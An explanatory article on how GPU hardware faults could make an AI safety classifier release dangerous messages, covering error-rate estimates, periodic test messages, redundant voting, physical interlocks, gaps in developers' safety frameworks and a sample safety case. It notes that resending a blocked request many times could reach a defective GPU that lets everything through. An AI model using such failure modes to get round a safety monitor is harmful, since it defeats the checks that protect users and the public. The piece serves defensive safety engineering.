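For a safety classifier, ordinary hardware errors are reassuringly rare. If each GPU judges ten messages a second, one GPU in 1,000 is defective, and a defective one gives a wrong output every 1,100 hours, the fleet will give one wrong output in about 40 billion messages. Not every wrong output changes a decision. A classifier that misses one dangerous message in 10,000 through its own mistakes would err about four million times as often.

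The worry is a GPU that fails constantly. If one GPU in a pool of 1,000 released every message it received, a user who sent the same forbidden request 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of reaching it, even without knowing that it was defective.

Constant failures are also the easiest to find. Once a minute, the operator can send each GPU a message that it must block. If a GPU handles ten messages a second, this test uses less than 0.2% of its capacity, and a GPU that releases everything is caught within about a minute. The test will miss rare, unpredictable failures, but these affect too few messages to help somebody who relies on resending blocked ones. If even one missed message would be unacceptable, the operator can have two GPUs judge every message. This protects against a defect in one of them, but not against a design error or Trojan that both share.

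### Controlling physical equipment

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that act physically, notes that a hardware fault can push a machine beyond its safe limits and impair its ability to reach a safe state. The survey recommends redundant sensors, fault containment, and interlocks, which physically prevent certain actions.

A data-centre accelerator alone is not good enough here. It has no failure-rate target and no built-in comparison to check its arithmetic, and an hour is too long to take to find a fault. It can still be used if a simpler component can override it. For a robot arm, for instance, a separate controller can limit speed and force whatever the model commands. The safety claim then depends mostly on the controller, which is small enough to verify thoroughly. If the equipment has no safe state and needs the model's answers continuously, the designer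 needs several computers and a vote on their outputs. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the component that takes a two-out-of-three vote must itself satisfy the ASIL B measures.

None of these standards shows that the model's decisions are good, because a badly trained model can make bad decisions on a chip that works correctly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises attempts to apply hardware safety methods to AI models, because those methods are designed to find failing parts and miss failures that arise when every part works.

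### What developers' safety documents say about hardware

Twelve AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published frameworks for managing severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.

The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses on dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its protections are divided into security measures, which prevent people from stealing the model's parameters or changing them without permission, and deployment measures, which include safety training and monitoring. Neither category covers hardware errors, although a check that detects tampering with stored parameters would also detect accidental corruption. Google discusses silent corruption in its technical reports on the Gemini models,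 but as an obstacle to efficient training.

NVIDIA, which makes the chips that many of these companies use, follows the same pattern in its own framework. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as the main hazards of frontier models. Its scoring method could easily include defective chips. It multiplies a hazard's frequency by two sums, one for duration and speed of onset and the other for how hard the hazard is to detect and predict. A rare, intermittent fault that appears suddenly and stays hidden would score 12 out of 64, because its low frequency offsets the high scores for being hard to notice.

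These two frameworks show that a company can publish a detailed framework without addressing hardware, but they are not enough to conclude that no developer considers hardware in its safety work. A company could reasonably defend the omission on the grounds that tests of its complete safeguards on production machines already include whatever errors those machines typically make. This defence is weaker if the tests ran on a few selected machines, or if the company makes a claim about the worst case.

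A safety case would be the natural place for the missing argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the established definition, which begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to show that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides such a document into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a safety classifier, the hardware part could be short:

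- **Objective:** hardware errors let through at most one dangerous message per billion.
- **Argument:** rare errors affect too few messages to matter, and regular test messages quickly expose GPUs that fail constantly.
- **Evidence:** the measured error rate of the company's own accelerators, and a trial in which defective GPUs from its fleet ran the classifier.
- **Scope:** accidental faults only, on the GPU models and software versions that the company tested.

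*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends recording the specific doubts, or "defeaters", that could undermine such an argument and deciding which to resolve first. The trial with defective GPUs deserves priority because no published experiment has measured how often a defective GPU changes a classifier's decision.
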